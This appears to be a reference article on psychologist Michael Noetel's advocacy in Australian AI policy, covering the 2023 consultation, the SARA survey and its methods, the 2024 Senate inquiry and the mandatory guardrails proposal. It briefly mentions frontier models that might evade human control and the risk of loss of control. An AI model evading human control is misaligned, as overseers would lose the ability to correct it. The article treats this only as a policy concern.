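# Michael Noetel's advocacy in Australian AI policy consultations and Senate inquiries

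## Noetel and the 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI

Michael Noetel is a psychologist at the University of Queensland who studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and public attitudes toward them. With Alexander Saeri and other colleagues, he runs the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which surveyed Australians in 2024 and 2025. He has used the results to argue that the federal government should regulate AI more firmly. While developing its own position, the government asked for public comment in 2023, proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in 2024 while a Senate committee held a separate inquiry, and later created an AI Safety Institute. The 2023 consultation closed more than five months before SARA began collecting responses.

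### Noetel's training and affiliations

In his University of Queensland staff biography, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, Noetel says he is an associate professor of psychology and an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He writes that four risks drive his work: sudden loss of control over AI, gradual disempowerment as people delegate decisions to it, concentration of power, and misuse by rogue actors. All four would harm society as a whole. He does not list biased or inaccurate software, which took up a good deal of the 2023 debate.

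He came to AI from research on health and education. A longer University of Queensland profile lists a doctorate from the Australian Catholic University and papers from 2019 to 2021 on children's exercise, screen time and online teaching. His speciality in those years was evidence synthesis, which means combining the findings of many studies. In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question using a procedure set in advance, and in a meta-analysis they combine the numerical results into one estimate. One of his reviews, from 2021, concluded that video improves learning in higher education. He has since applied the same methods to AI, including in a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. The study had 272 experts and covered 24 kinds of AI risk.

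Noetel had also worked with some of his collaborators before the move. Saeri, Peter Slattery and Emily Grundy were among his co-authors on a 2021 paper about COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. All four worked together again on *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which compiled a database of the AI risks that earlier researchers had described. That paper lists Noetel under the University of Queensland and Ready Research, the group that designed and ran the first SARA with the university. It does not yet list him under MIT.

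Noetel also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which directs more than AU$7.5 million a year to aid programs it judges cost-effective, though another version of his University of Queensland biography lists him as a director. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many of its members consider the risk of an AI catastrophe a top priority. Organisers from the movement helped drive the campaign around the 2023 consultation, but this does not show that Noetel took part. He writes in the longer profile that he has briefed federal departments and parliamentarians, but he gives no dates, so this does not establish his involvement either.

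### Consultations, inquiries, submissions and testimony

In a consultation, a government department publishes a paper, usually with a list of questions, and anyone may send a written answer, called a submission, before a deadline. People can ask the department to keep their submissions private. Officials read the submissions and advise their minister, and the government decides what to do in response.

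Parliament runs inquiries. The Senate sets up a select committee, a temporary group of senators from several parties, and gives it terms of reference. As in a consultation, the committee collects submissions, but it also questions witnesses at hearings and publishes a report with recommendations that the government is free to reject. The report of the 2024 inquiry, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), has separate appendices for submissions and for hearings and witnesses. Anyone can write to a committee, but only people it invites give spoken evidence. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity that campaigns on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), did both in 2024. Its *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* links to the submission and a recording of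 the evidence.

The 2023 process was a consultation, so nobody testified, but people did talk to officials. In *Australian Government's interim response safe and responsible AI consultation*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

### What the government asked in June 2023

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 by releasing two papers, which he introduced in a statement titled *Safe and responsible AI*. One was a report on generative AI from Australia's Chief Scientist. The other was the discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, on which the government wanted comment. The government's consultations on AI had begun in March 2022, according to a briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) to its minister.

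The discussion paper sought to identify gaps in existing Australian law and governance and asked 20 questions, according to the law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023). The first questions concerned definitions. Others, which Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* restates, were more politically contested. Question 14 asked whether respondents supported a risk-based approach, and question 20 asked whether such an approach should be voluntary or required by regulation. In its call for views, *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023), the department invited ideas for voluntary tools and principles, enforceable laws and standards, or both.

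Under a risk-based approach, the duties on a developer or user of AI grow with the harm the system could do. The paper proposed treating systems as high-risk if their effects were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the paper's two examples were robots in surgery and self-driving cars. Both are specific uses of AI, so an official can consider what happens if a surgical robot fails, for example, and set the rules to match.

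Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use to grade. The same model may draft a company's emails and help somebody plan a cyber attack. Three days before submissions closed, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected in its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) that the government's approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new dangers to public safety from such models. For people with Noetel's concerns, this was the most important gap, since loss of control and catastrophic misuse depend more on what a model can do than on the setting in which a business uses it.

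The department first set a deadline of 26 July, then extended it to 4 August. It received 510 submissions and published all but about sixty. The counter in the department's *Published responses* shows 447, though the introduction above it gives 448.

### The AI safety campaign around the consultation

No public record confirms that Noetel, Saeri or Ready Research made a submission to the consultation or signed the open letter about AI safety that campaigners sent to Husic in July 2023.

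A forum post from that month, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), links Saeri to the campaign. It lists two contacts for readers who want to stay involved: Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy, and Saeri, with an email address at the same charity. The post does not mention Noetel.

The letter came from Australians for AI Safety, whose spokesman was Sadler. The group asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside more familiar ones, work with other countries on governance, and support research into AI safety. In the group's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed such fears as "darkly negative". Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University and the only signatory named in the release, called for regulation that would force AI companies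 to be open about how their models work and what they can do.

Good Ancestors Policy made a submission of its own, and it is the nearest documented statement from 2023 of the kind of demands that Noetel would make a year later. Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI* lists five requests:

- acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic and existential harm;
- widen the government's risk management from present harms, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, to worse versions of them and to new dangers such as "rogue AIs";
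- lead and join international agreements on the full range of risks;
- build expertise in Australia, with money for safety research and an Australian laboratory to assess AI models and build safe ones;
- make sure that people can obtain justice when an AI harms them, through laws that hold somebody accountable.

The charity explained its position more fully in October 2023, in a submission to a separate New South Wales inquiry. Officials there rated AI projects mainly by how people would use them. In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), Good Ancestors Policy proposed a "second axis" for the danger of the system itself, whatever its use. The charity argued, for example, that a chatbot that can explain how to obtain a pandemic virus is dangerous even if the business deploying it only wants help with customer service. It also asked for a national AI safety laboratory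 and for developers to stay liable for the harm that unpredictable systems cause.

The laboratory was an early version of Good Ancestors Policy's request for an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. By 2024 the charity was asking for an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety, and work with its counterparts abroad. The only difference in 2023 was that the charity wanted the laboratory to build models as well as test them.

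Noetel's own list of demands, from March 2024, also includes a safety laboratory, corporate liability and public funding for research. This overlap is not evidence that he helped write the charity's submissions, and these ideas were widely discussed at the time.

The campaign also affects how the 510 submissions should be read. Good Ancestors Policy ran workshops around the country where people learned how the process worked and got help with their drafts. About 50 people had attended by the time of the July post. Roughly three quarters expected to make a submission, and about 70 per cent thought they would probably not have done so without the workshop. *Submission to government* (2023), an anonymous response prepared with a similar group, AI Safety Melbourne, says that the government's paper never defined "safe and responsible AI". None of this is improper, and industry associations help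 their members in the same way. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources took the share of submissions from individuals, a little over a fifth, as a sign that citizens care about the subject. That share is about a hundred people, and more than thirty of them came from the workshops if the participants did as they expected. Submissions show what motivated people want, so the government would need a survey to find out what everybody else thinks.

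### The interim response of January 2024

In its interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government reported that almost all submitters wanted it to act against the harms of AI and broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI act. The government therefore already knew that compulsory rules had considerable support before SARA was run.

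The government's promises were more cautious. It asked the National AI Centre to work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, a practical guide for businesses. It would also consider voluntary labels for AI-generated material and appoint a temporary group of expert advisers. It undertook to "consider mandatory safeguards" for people who develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings", and to consult again on rules about testing, transparency and accountability. The document is inconsistent about the safeguards. In one passage the government intends to consider "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which implies that there will be some, but in a later one it intends to consider "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate".

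The interim response gave frontier models more weight than the government had in June. It accepted that existing regulation did not deal with them adequately and that they might need specific obligations, and it noted that models from overseas end up inside Australian products. In July an organiser of the open letter had thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in global negotiations on AI. In November Australia joined the European Union and 27 other countries in a declaration on AI safety, which Husic announced in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. The interim response adopted the declaration's language about "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". It also reported that Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes, but its own plans for testing and international work did not include an Australian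 one.

The SARA survey began on 18 January 2024, the day after the government published its response, so its results could not have influenced the consultation. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) first used them to criticise the consultation's outcome, arguing on 11 March in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that the public wanted firmer regulation than the government's "targeted and voluntary approach". They also cited the roughly 500 submissions from the previous year as a sign of rising concern, without claiming to have made one.

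## The early 2024 survey and the demands built on it

SARA gave Noetel and his colleagues evidence about the views of the wider public, beyond the people who had written to the government in 2023. The University of Queensland ran the survey with 1,141 adults living in Australia between 18 January and 5 February 2024. It asked how concerned they were about 14 possible harms from AI, what the government should do first, and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction.

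The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the project, and Noetel chairs the effective altruism movement's Australian organisation. A team member later estimated that the work took three people about two weeks full-time. The funding is a reason to look closely at the questions, which were written by researchers with a particular interest in catastrophic risk, but not to doubt the arithmetic. The team said it would put its data and code online.

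### From 1,141 answers to a national estimate

A company called the Online Research Unit recruited the respondents from its online survey panel. The team set quotas for gender, age group, and state or territory, so that the sample resembled the country on those three counts. But quotas do nothing about characteristics they leave out, such as education, and a small group still yields only a few respondents. To deal with both problems, the team used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), a method that pollsters also use to forecast elections. It works as follows:

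1. Divide the population into cells, one for each combination of sex, age group, state and level of education.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from those four characteristics. The model is "multilevel" because it pulls the estimate for a group with few respondents towards the average for everyone else.
3. Use the model to predict the share of people in each cell who would give a certain answer, even if the survey reached nobody in that cell.
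4. Multiply each prediction by the number of people in the cell according to the 2021 Census, add up the results, and divide by the total population.

If cell *j* contains *N<sub>j</sub>* people and the model predicts that a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of them agree, the national estimate is Σ*N<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>* / Σ*N<sub>j</sub>*.

In an invented example with two cells, a survey reaches 600 people with degrees and 400 without, and 90 per cent of the graduates and 70 per cent of the others want an AI regulator. The raw total is 82 per cent. If the census shows that only 30 per cent of adults have degrees, the estimate falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76 per cent.

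Suppose that five of the non-graduates live in Tasmania and all five want a regulator. That is too few people to show that every Tasmanian without a degree wants one. If the model gives the 70 per cent average for all non-graduates as much weight as 20 respondents, its estimate for the Tasmanians is (5 × 100 + 20 × 70) / 25 = 76 per cent. With 100 unanimous Tasmanians, it would be 95 per cent. A real model estimates how much weight to give the average from how much the groups differ.

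MRP can correct only for the characteristics in the model. SARA's model did not include political preference, which may affect views on AI regulation. In an April 2023 poll of US adults by Rethink Priorities, an American research charity, Democrats were more supportive of an AI regulator than Republicans were. People who join online panels may also differ from people of the same age, sex, state and education who do not. In the American poll, people who seldom used the internet tended to worry more about AI, so an online sample may understate concern. Chance alone could shift SARA's percentages by about three points either way. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but these problems could hardly turn an 80 per cent majority into a minority.

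### What Australians supported and what they feared

The headline figure in the March 2024 article by Noetel, Saeri and Graham is that eight in ten Australians agreed with a one-sentence statement on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had released the statement in 2023 with the signatures of prominent AI researchers and executives. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In their article, Noetel and colleagues wrote of "catastrophic risks" instead of extinction, and of a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. Both changes affect the meaning, because many events would be catastrophic without threatening the species, and people can consider AI and nuclear war global priorities without wanting to spend as much on AI.

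Support for a regulator was even higher, with about 86 per cent, which the team rounds to nine in ten, wanting a national body to govern AI much as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines and medical devices. Two-thirds would back a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. The team reported in the article that nine in ten thought Australia should lead international efforts, but elsewhere put the figure at eight in ten.

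Respondents also chose their top three priorities for the government. Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first, though an option could come first without a majority. At least one in four people chose each of several others: safety audits before release, liability for AI companies, preventing extinction, limiting job losses, and making sure people know when AI produced something. The top option was also the broadest, covering anything from a failed power grid to human extinction, and fewer people chose the separate option about extinction.

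About one in three respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. If 80 per cent wanted the world to treat extinction as a priority, then nearly half of all respondents wanted this while thinking extinction less than moderately likely. These views are consistent, since people also insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. But the 80 per cent figure does not measure how many Australians expect a disaster.

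Four in ten respondents supported developing AI and three in ten opposed it, so the sample as a whole was not hostile to AI. About four in ten thought it would do more good than harm, and about as many thought the opposite. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) records a similar split in 2024, when 52 per cent of Australians said the risks outweighed the benefits and 45 per cent said the opposite. By 2026 the split was 64 to 34.

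The American polls from 2023 covered many of the same topics. The figures on extinction as a global priority come from a second poll that Rethink Priorities ran in June, and the rest come from the April poll.

| Subject | Australia (SARA, early 2024) | United States (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 80% agree | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| A national regulator like the one for medicines | 86% in favour | 70% in favour, 21% against |
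| A pause in AI development or research | about two-thirds in favour | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely | about one in three | 22% |
| AI's rank among possible causes of extinction | third, behind nuclear war and climate change | last of five named causes |
| Overall effect of AI | about 40% more good, 40% more harm | 48% more good, 31% more harm |

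Australians look more worried in every row. Some of the gap may be real, and some may come from the wording or the months between the surveys. Polls within one country differ nearly as much. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured an AI regulator, using almost the same question that drew 70 per cent in April. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", and only 9 per cent of its respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48 per cent in April. A majority supported a regulator under each wording, but the size of that majority varied.

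### The case against the interim response

Noetel and colleagues used the results to argue that the government had misjudged the public. They said the interim response would strengthen laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, and otherwise relied on voluntary measures. Australians worried more about AI systems that are unsafe, untrustworthy or misaligned with human values, and about cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and damage to critical infrastructure. They worried least about AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions. The article therefore called for a laboratory able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems, a dedicated regulator, robust standards, independent audits of high-risk systems, corporate liability, more public money for safety research, and a say for the public in how the country governs AI.

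The article's account of the government's plan leaves out the government's promise to consider mandatory safeguards and its concession about frontier models. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that the government had ruled out mandatory safeguards, when it had only declined to commit to them. The team did acknowledge the planned safeguards elsewhere, and it called action on privacy and misinformation a positive step.

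The claim about what worries people most is also weaker than it looks, because the order changes with the question. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by the Safe AI Campaign, which wants guardrails, lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. When SARA's 2025 edition asked what stops people using AI, privacy came first at 57 per cent, as Noetel reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Fear of surveillance is not quite the same as reluctance to type personal details into a chatbot, but a minister could fairly have replied that stronger privacy law answers a worry many Australians have.

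Roy Morgan's polls provide another check because respondents answered in their own words. The company asked Australians whether AI creates more problems than it solves, and why. In *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), those who thought so most often mentioned job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the scope for misuse, which fits SARA quite well. In *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), the five most common reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity, inaccurate answers, environmental damage, misinformation, and lost jobs. Catastrophe was not among them, and people seldom raise it themselves, although they rank it highly when a researcher lists it.

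The evidence for compulsory rules is better. SARA surveyed people recruited by a panel company and found the same support for such rules as the government had found among people who made submissions. The American polls also suggest support for them.

Even so, public support does not settle what a government should do. Respondents can say how much protection they want, but they are poorly placed to judge which institution would provide it. The 86 per cent who liked the idea of a new regulator might have been just as happy with more powers for the existing ones. The published results also bear directly on only some of the seven demands, chiefly the regulator, audits and liability. They support the demand for audits only partly, because respondents backed checks on AI models before release, while the article asked for audits of high-risk systems. Noetel and colleagues needed expert arguments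 for the remaining demands, and beside the list they linked to a paper on regulating frontier AI and an open letter on existential threats.

The survey does put a burden on the government. If most of the public wants compulsory protection and ministers prefer a voluntary standard, the ministers should be able to explain why the public is wrong or why the cost is too high. The article goes further, moving straight from what Australians "want" to what the government "needs" to do.

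### Objections to the questions

Soon after the team released the results, a reader noted that respondents' answers were very close to the opinions of specialists in existential risk, and worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. A team member replied that the similarity was not very surprising, because members of the public had put the risk from AI at about 5 per cent in an earlier forecasting project, and most people struggle to distinguish probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent. The reader answered that SARA's results seemed to imply a figure above 5 per cent, which the team member had not explained.

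Good evidence suggests that concern about AI is often shallow. In the American poll of June 2023, 59 per cent agreed with the extinction statement, yet 68 per cent worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction, and 9 per cent mentioned AI. The year before, 17 per cent had picked AI from a list provided by YouGov. Climate change rose from 38 per cent with the list to 58 per cent without it, so mentions of AI seem to depend unusually heavily on prompting.

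That does not prove that respondents exaggerate, and some may have kept quiet about AI for fear of sounding silly. To test for this, the April 2023 poll asked Americans what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent, but only 9 per cent said they thought so themselves. If people project their private opinions onto others, respondents were understating their own concern, though they may just have guessed badly.

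The extinction statement itself is also open to objection, because experts wrote it to attract signatures, it contains no opposing argument, and agreeing with it requires nothing further of respondents. The article tells readers that the idea of an AI catastrophe is "heavily contested", but respondents did not see that warning. It is hard to say how much a counterargument would have changed their responses. When the April poll mentioned that some technology leaders opposed a pause, 51 per cent supported one, compared with 58 to 61 per cent in earlier YouGov polls. But one of the YouGov versions also included a short opposing argument, and 60 per cent still supported a pause.

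In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many American respondents who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement said that other threats were more imminent, or that AI might become a threat later but was not one yet. Only about 9 per cent said that humans would keep AI under control. Anyone who asks for public money to reduce AI risk therefore has to address how that risk compares with other threats. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agreed with the statement might not support policies that would really put AI on a level with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

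The survey's most serious weakness is that respondents did not have to give anything up. A new regulator costs money, and audits may delay useful products. The team member conceded that nobody knew whether more prominent trade-offs would have changed the answers, and asked for suggestions. To explain why respondents supported AI but also wanted strict rules, the team member said that Australians want nuclear submarines and also support a ban on nuclear weapons, because in both cases they want to be safe.

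The 2025 edition did include trade-offs. Noetel reports that 80 per cent of respondents would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This answers part of the objection, but the question states exactly how much the risk would fall, which nobody could know for a real policy, and a delay is easier to accept than a tax or a lost job.

### Roy Morgan's lower figures

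In text-message polls, Roy Morgan asked Australians the blunter yes-or-no question of whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". The share who said yes rose from 20 per cent of 1,481 people in August 2023 to 25 per cent of 3,543 people in October 2025. That rise is larger than chance would normally produce. Only the first poll included 16- and 17-year-olds, but that is unlikely to account for the increase.

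Roy Morgan ran the 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group whose coordinator, Nik Samoylov, used the results to call for regulation and a ban on dangerous AI, so the lower numbers do not reflect a more sceptical sponsor. The time limit probably explains much of the difference from SARA's one in three, since SARA asked about 50 years. In the April 2023 American poll, 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

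Roy Morgan's result is harder to reconcile with the 80 per cent in SARA's headline. Taken literally, even a tiny chance of extinction is "a risk", so anyone who thinks the danger deserves a global effort might be expected to say yes to Roy Morgan's question. Yet four in five respondents said no in August 2023, and five months later four in five agreed in SARA that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. If both samples represent the country, at least 60 per cent of Australians held both opinions. Some of them may expect the danger to arrive after 2043, and others may have taken "a risk" to mean a serious one. Many of the rest probably agreed with SARA's statement because they favoured caution in general.

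## The Senate inquiry and the guardrails proposals of 2024

On 26 March 2024, fifteen days after Noetel, Saeri and Graham published their article, the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. Its six members were two senators from the governing Labor Party, two from the opposition Coalition, one from the Greens, and the independent David Pocock. The terms of reference covered the opportunities of AI, its biases and errors, threats to democracy, and effects on the environment. They did not mention catastrophic risk, so anyone who wanted the senators to consider it had to raise it. The committee received 245 public submissions, held six days of hearings between May and September, and reported in November.

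### How the survey reached the committee

Ready Research, the group behind SARA, made Submission 48. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists it only under the group's name, so the entry does not show whether Noetel wrote any of it. In the report's chapter on regulation, Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the committee cited the first page of Submission 48 as support for a body that would oversee AI and evaluate models, such as an AI safety institute. It cited five other submissions for the same point. One came from Noetel's frequent co-author Peter Slattery, and others came from the technology company Infosys and a national research centre on automated decision-making. The idea therefore had some support outside the AI safety movement.

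The committee took SARA from Submission 105, by Good Ancestors Policy, and the chapter does not cite Ready Research for the survey. It reported only that compulsory audits of AI systems before release were the respondents' second most popular priority for the government, and placed this beside proposals from Infosys and the Kingston AI Group for new kinds of AI audit. It did not mention there that the most popular priority had been to prevent "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes", or that 80 per cent of respondents had endorsed the statement on extinction. This was a sensible choice for a committee considering legislation, because support for audits points to a particular policy and a senator can accept it without having a view about extinction.

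Submission 105 covered much more than public opinion. Good Ancestors Policy says in its summary that the submission described how people might misuse AI or lose control of it, and focused on how Australia could establish an AI Safety Institute. The charity also asked the government to change its import rules so that suppliers would have to screen synthetic DNA for safety. This would add a check outside the AI system, because someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a virus still has to obtain the genetic material.

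Submission 96 came from Australians for AI Safety, the group that had organised the open letter to Husic in 2023. More than 40 Australian AI experts joined it in calling for an institute. They argued that people often learn about safety only after something goes wrong, and that Australia could not wait for that with systems that might match or surpass human abilities. Neither Parliament's list nor the group's media release about the inquiry names the experts, so neither shows whether Noetel signed.

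Australians for AI Safety's release *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) uses Noetel's research. It repeats the March article's 80 per cent headline and adds that "most respondents" wanted the government to focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. That claim goes further than the survey's ranking of priorities, which does not show majority support for the top option.

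### The case for an institute

Noetel did not testify. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence lists neither him nor anyone representing Ready Research in its appendix of witnesses. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors Policy and Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, argued for an institute in person on 16 August 2024. Pour's company tests advanced models for dangers such as cyber attacks, bioterrorism and loss of control.

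Sadler told the senators that the existing National AI Centre could not do the job because its purpose was to encourage businesses to adopt AI. In testimony quoted in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024), he said this left the centre with a "competing requirement with safety". He wanted an institute on the British model, focused on the risks of the next generation of frontier models. This is a familiar concern in regulation, because officials whose success depends on wider use of a product have a reason to play down its faults. The centre was not becoming more independent either, as the 2024–25 budget included $21.6 million to bring it inside the industry department.

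Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose "grave risks to public safety", and that the results could be catastrophic if the government failed to deal with them. He also argued that an institute would help Australia build a new export industry. According to the campaigners' release, the global AI assurance industry, made up of companies that check whether AI is safe, could be worth US$276 billion by the end of the decade. The forecast does not estimate Australia's share. Pour's company worked with AI developers and governments on safety tests, so it could reasonably have expected to benefit.

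Sadler, too, tied safety to economic growth, saying in the release that the government would not achieve its economic ambitions for AI unless it could convince Australians that it was working to make AI safe. The argument suited an inquiry into AI adoption, and ministers already accepted much of its premise. The government's 2023 discussion paper had attributed Australia's low use of AI partly to a lack of public trust.

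Microsoft, which gave evidence shortly before Sadler and Pour, also favoured an institute. Lee Hickin, who led its AI policy work in Asia, said Australia had an opportunity to join the network of institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea were forming. But he described their focus as "investing in learning, development and skills". An institute of that kind would place far fewer demands on Microsoft than one that looked for dangerous abilities in its models.

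Pocock was the most receptive senator. According to Australians for AI Safety, he worried that Husic was creating temporary advisory groups instead of a lasting institution. After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, he said it "seems very doable to me". He asked Sadler and Pour for more detail on funding and structure, and they answered in writing on 29 August. They also sent the committee written answers on deepfakes, participation at work, how to engage the government on AI safety, and how the Canadian and European AI acts might apply in Australia.

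The release does not present SARA as part of either man's evidence, so it is unconfirmed whether they used the survey at the hearing. Even if they did, it would have supported an institute only indirectly, because its question was about a regulator like the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market. The institute that Good Ancestors Policy proposed might discover that a model was dangerous, but someone else would need the legal power to act.

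### The guardrails paper of September 2024

The government proposed such powers three weeks later, on 5 September, when Husic released a paper setting out ten legal duties, called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. A temporary expert group had helped the department draft them. In January the government had promised only to consider compulsory safeguards, so the proposal went clearly further than the policy Noetel and colleagues had criticised in March. In its announcement, the department credited the 2023 consultation with showing that Australians wanted stronger regulation.

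The guardrails covered testing, transparency and accountability. According to Cosmos' *Government’s new “AI guardrails” draw mixed response from experts*, organisations would have to set up and publish accountability processes, manage the quality and origin of their data, and ensure that people could control or intervene in AI systems. They would also have to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards, tell users when AI was involved, and share information with other companies in the supply chain. The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day so businesses could adopt these practices before any law required them.

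The paper set out three ways to make the guardrails compulsory:

- write them into existing laws, one area of regulation at a time;
- pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it;
- pass a new AI Act covering the whole economy.

The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which have too many uses to fit within any one area of existing law. The paper proposed principles for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, but it did not settle how to treat general-purpose models and asked for views on how the principles might apply to them. It accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for instance as a weapon. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the charity Good Ancestors called the paper "a substantial increase in maturity" from its 2023 predecessor.

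Noetel gave his own view the same day in a comment for journalists, published in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*. He called the proposal a "promising direction" that addressed many risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and a lack of human oversight. But he said researchers and the public shared a more serious fear that people might lose control of the next generation of AI or use it for biological or cyber attacks. He asked the government to consider the European Union's approach, which sets requirements for general-purpose systems that could pose systemic risks.

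Noetel mainly argued that regulation works best when it targets whoever can manage the risk. An Australian hospital that builds a service on an American company's model cannot inspect how the company trained it, and can do little about a dangerous ability the training produced. He therefore wanted rules to push developers to make their products "safe by design". This proposal was more specific than the seven demands in the March article. He did not mention an institute, although that article had asked for a safety laboratory.

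Other experts' evidence complicates this argument. Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, commented in the same collection that some risks appear only when people use an AI system in a hospital or law practice, and that nobody can predict them from the model's performance alone. Safe design by the developer would not remove those risks, so the hospital would still need its own duties. Enforcement is another difficulty. The Kingston AI Group told the Senate committee that the AI industry is largely based overseas, and that Australia should hold companies to what they say about their products instead of trying to regulate the industry itself. That would be easier to enforce, but it would do little about dangers that a company's claims did not cover.

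Noetel also objected that the consultation, which closed on 4 October, gave the public only a month. He said this put civil society at a disadvantage against well-funded technology companies. The 2023 consultation had lasted about nine weeks, and a campaign like Good Ancestors Policy's workshops would have been hard to organise in four weeks. Others, including the Australian Academy of Science, wanted the government to hurry. The academy's president said that "time is of the essence". Whether Noetel or Ready Research made a formal submission by the deadline is unconfirmed.

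In the same comment, Noetel said that the guardrails paper "cites our research and acknowledges public concerns", but did not specify which research. A note headed "Cited research" below his comment links to both SARA's technical report and the AI Risk Repository, the database he had built with Slattery, Saeri and others. The note may only list the studies behind his own remarks about researchers and the public, so it does not establish that the government cited the repository. His mention of public concerns suggests that he meant SARA, but he could also have meant the repository.

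The government also cited a survey by a second University of Queensland team, according to Steve Lockey, a member of that team who studies trust in organisations. The survey found that 70 per cent of Australians thought AI regulation necessary. Lockey's colleague Nicole Gillespie reported that Australians preferred regulation by the government and existing regulators, or by a dedicated independent body, to regulation by industry. The support for a new regulator in SARA's results may therefore reflect a wish for public control of AI as much as a wish for a new agency. Lockey's team also found that belief in adequate safeguards predicted trust in AI better than its perceived benefits or risks. This is better evidence than anything in SARA for Sadler's claim that safety would help adoption, though a correlation cannot show that new safeguards would create trust.

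### The committee's recommendations

The committee published its final report in November 2024. It defined frontier models as general-purpose systems that could severely threaten public safety and global security, for example by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Its short passage on catastrophic risk relies on the Bletchley Declaration and on Good Ancestors Policy's account of what Australia had promised by signing it. Those promises included developing ways to evaluate models, supporting an international network of safety research, and cooperating more closely with other countries. The passage cites neither Ready Research nor SARA, which is reasonable, since an opinion survey cannot show how dangerous a model is. The senators' own comments were about preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes", which covers deliberate misuse but not the sudden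 loss of control that Noetel lists among his main concerns.

The first three of the committee's 13 recommendations dealt with legislation. The committee asked for a dedicated AI Act and rejected only adding guardrails to existing laws, because this would leave gaps and inconsistencies. It wanted the act to define high-risk uses by general principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. The third recommendation was for the list to explicitly include general-purpose models.

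This was close to what Noetel had asked for in September, but the committee's reasons did not include catastrophic risk. It objected to the secrecy and market power of the companies that build such models, their use of copyrighted work and personal data, and their evasive answers to senators. Amazon would not disclose specific sources of its training data. Meta did not answer when asked whether it had trained its models on private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. When the committee gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training, the company repeated that it used only publicly available data.

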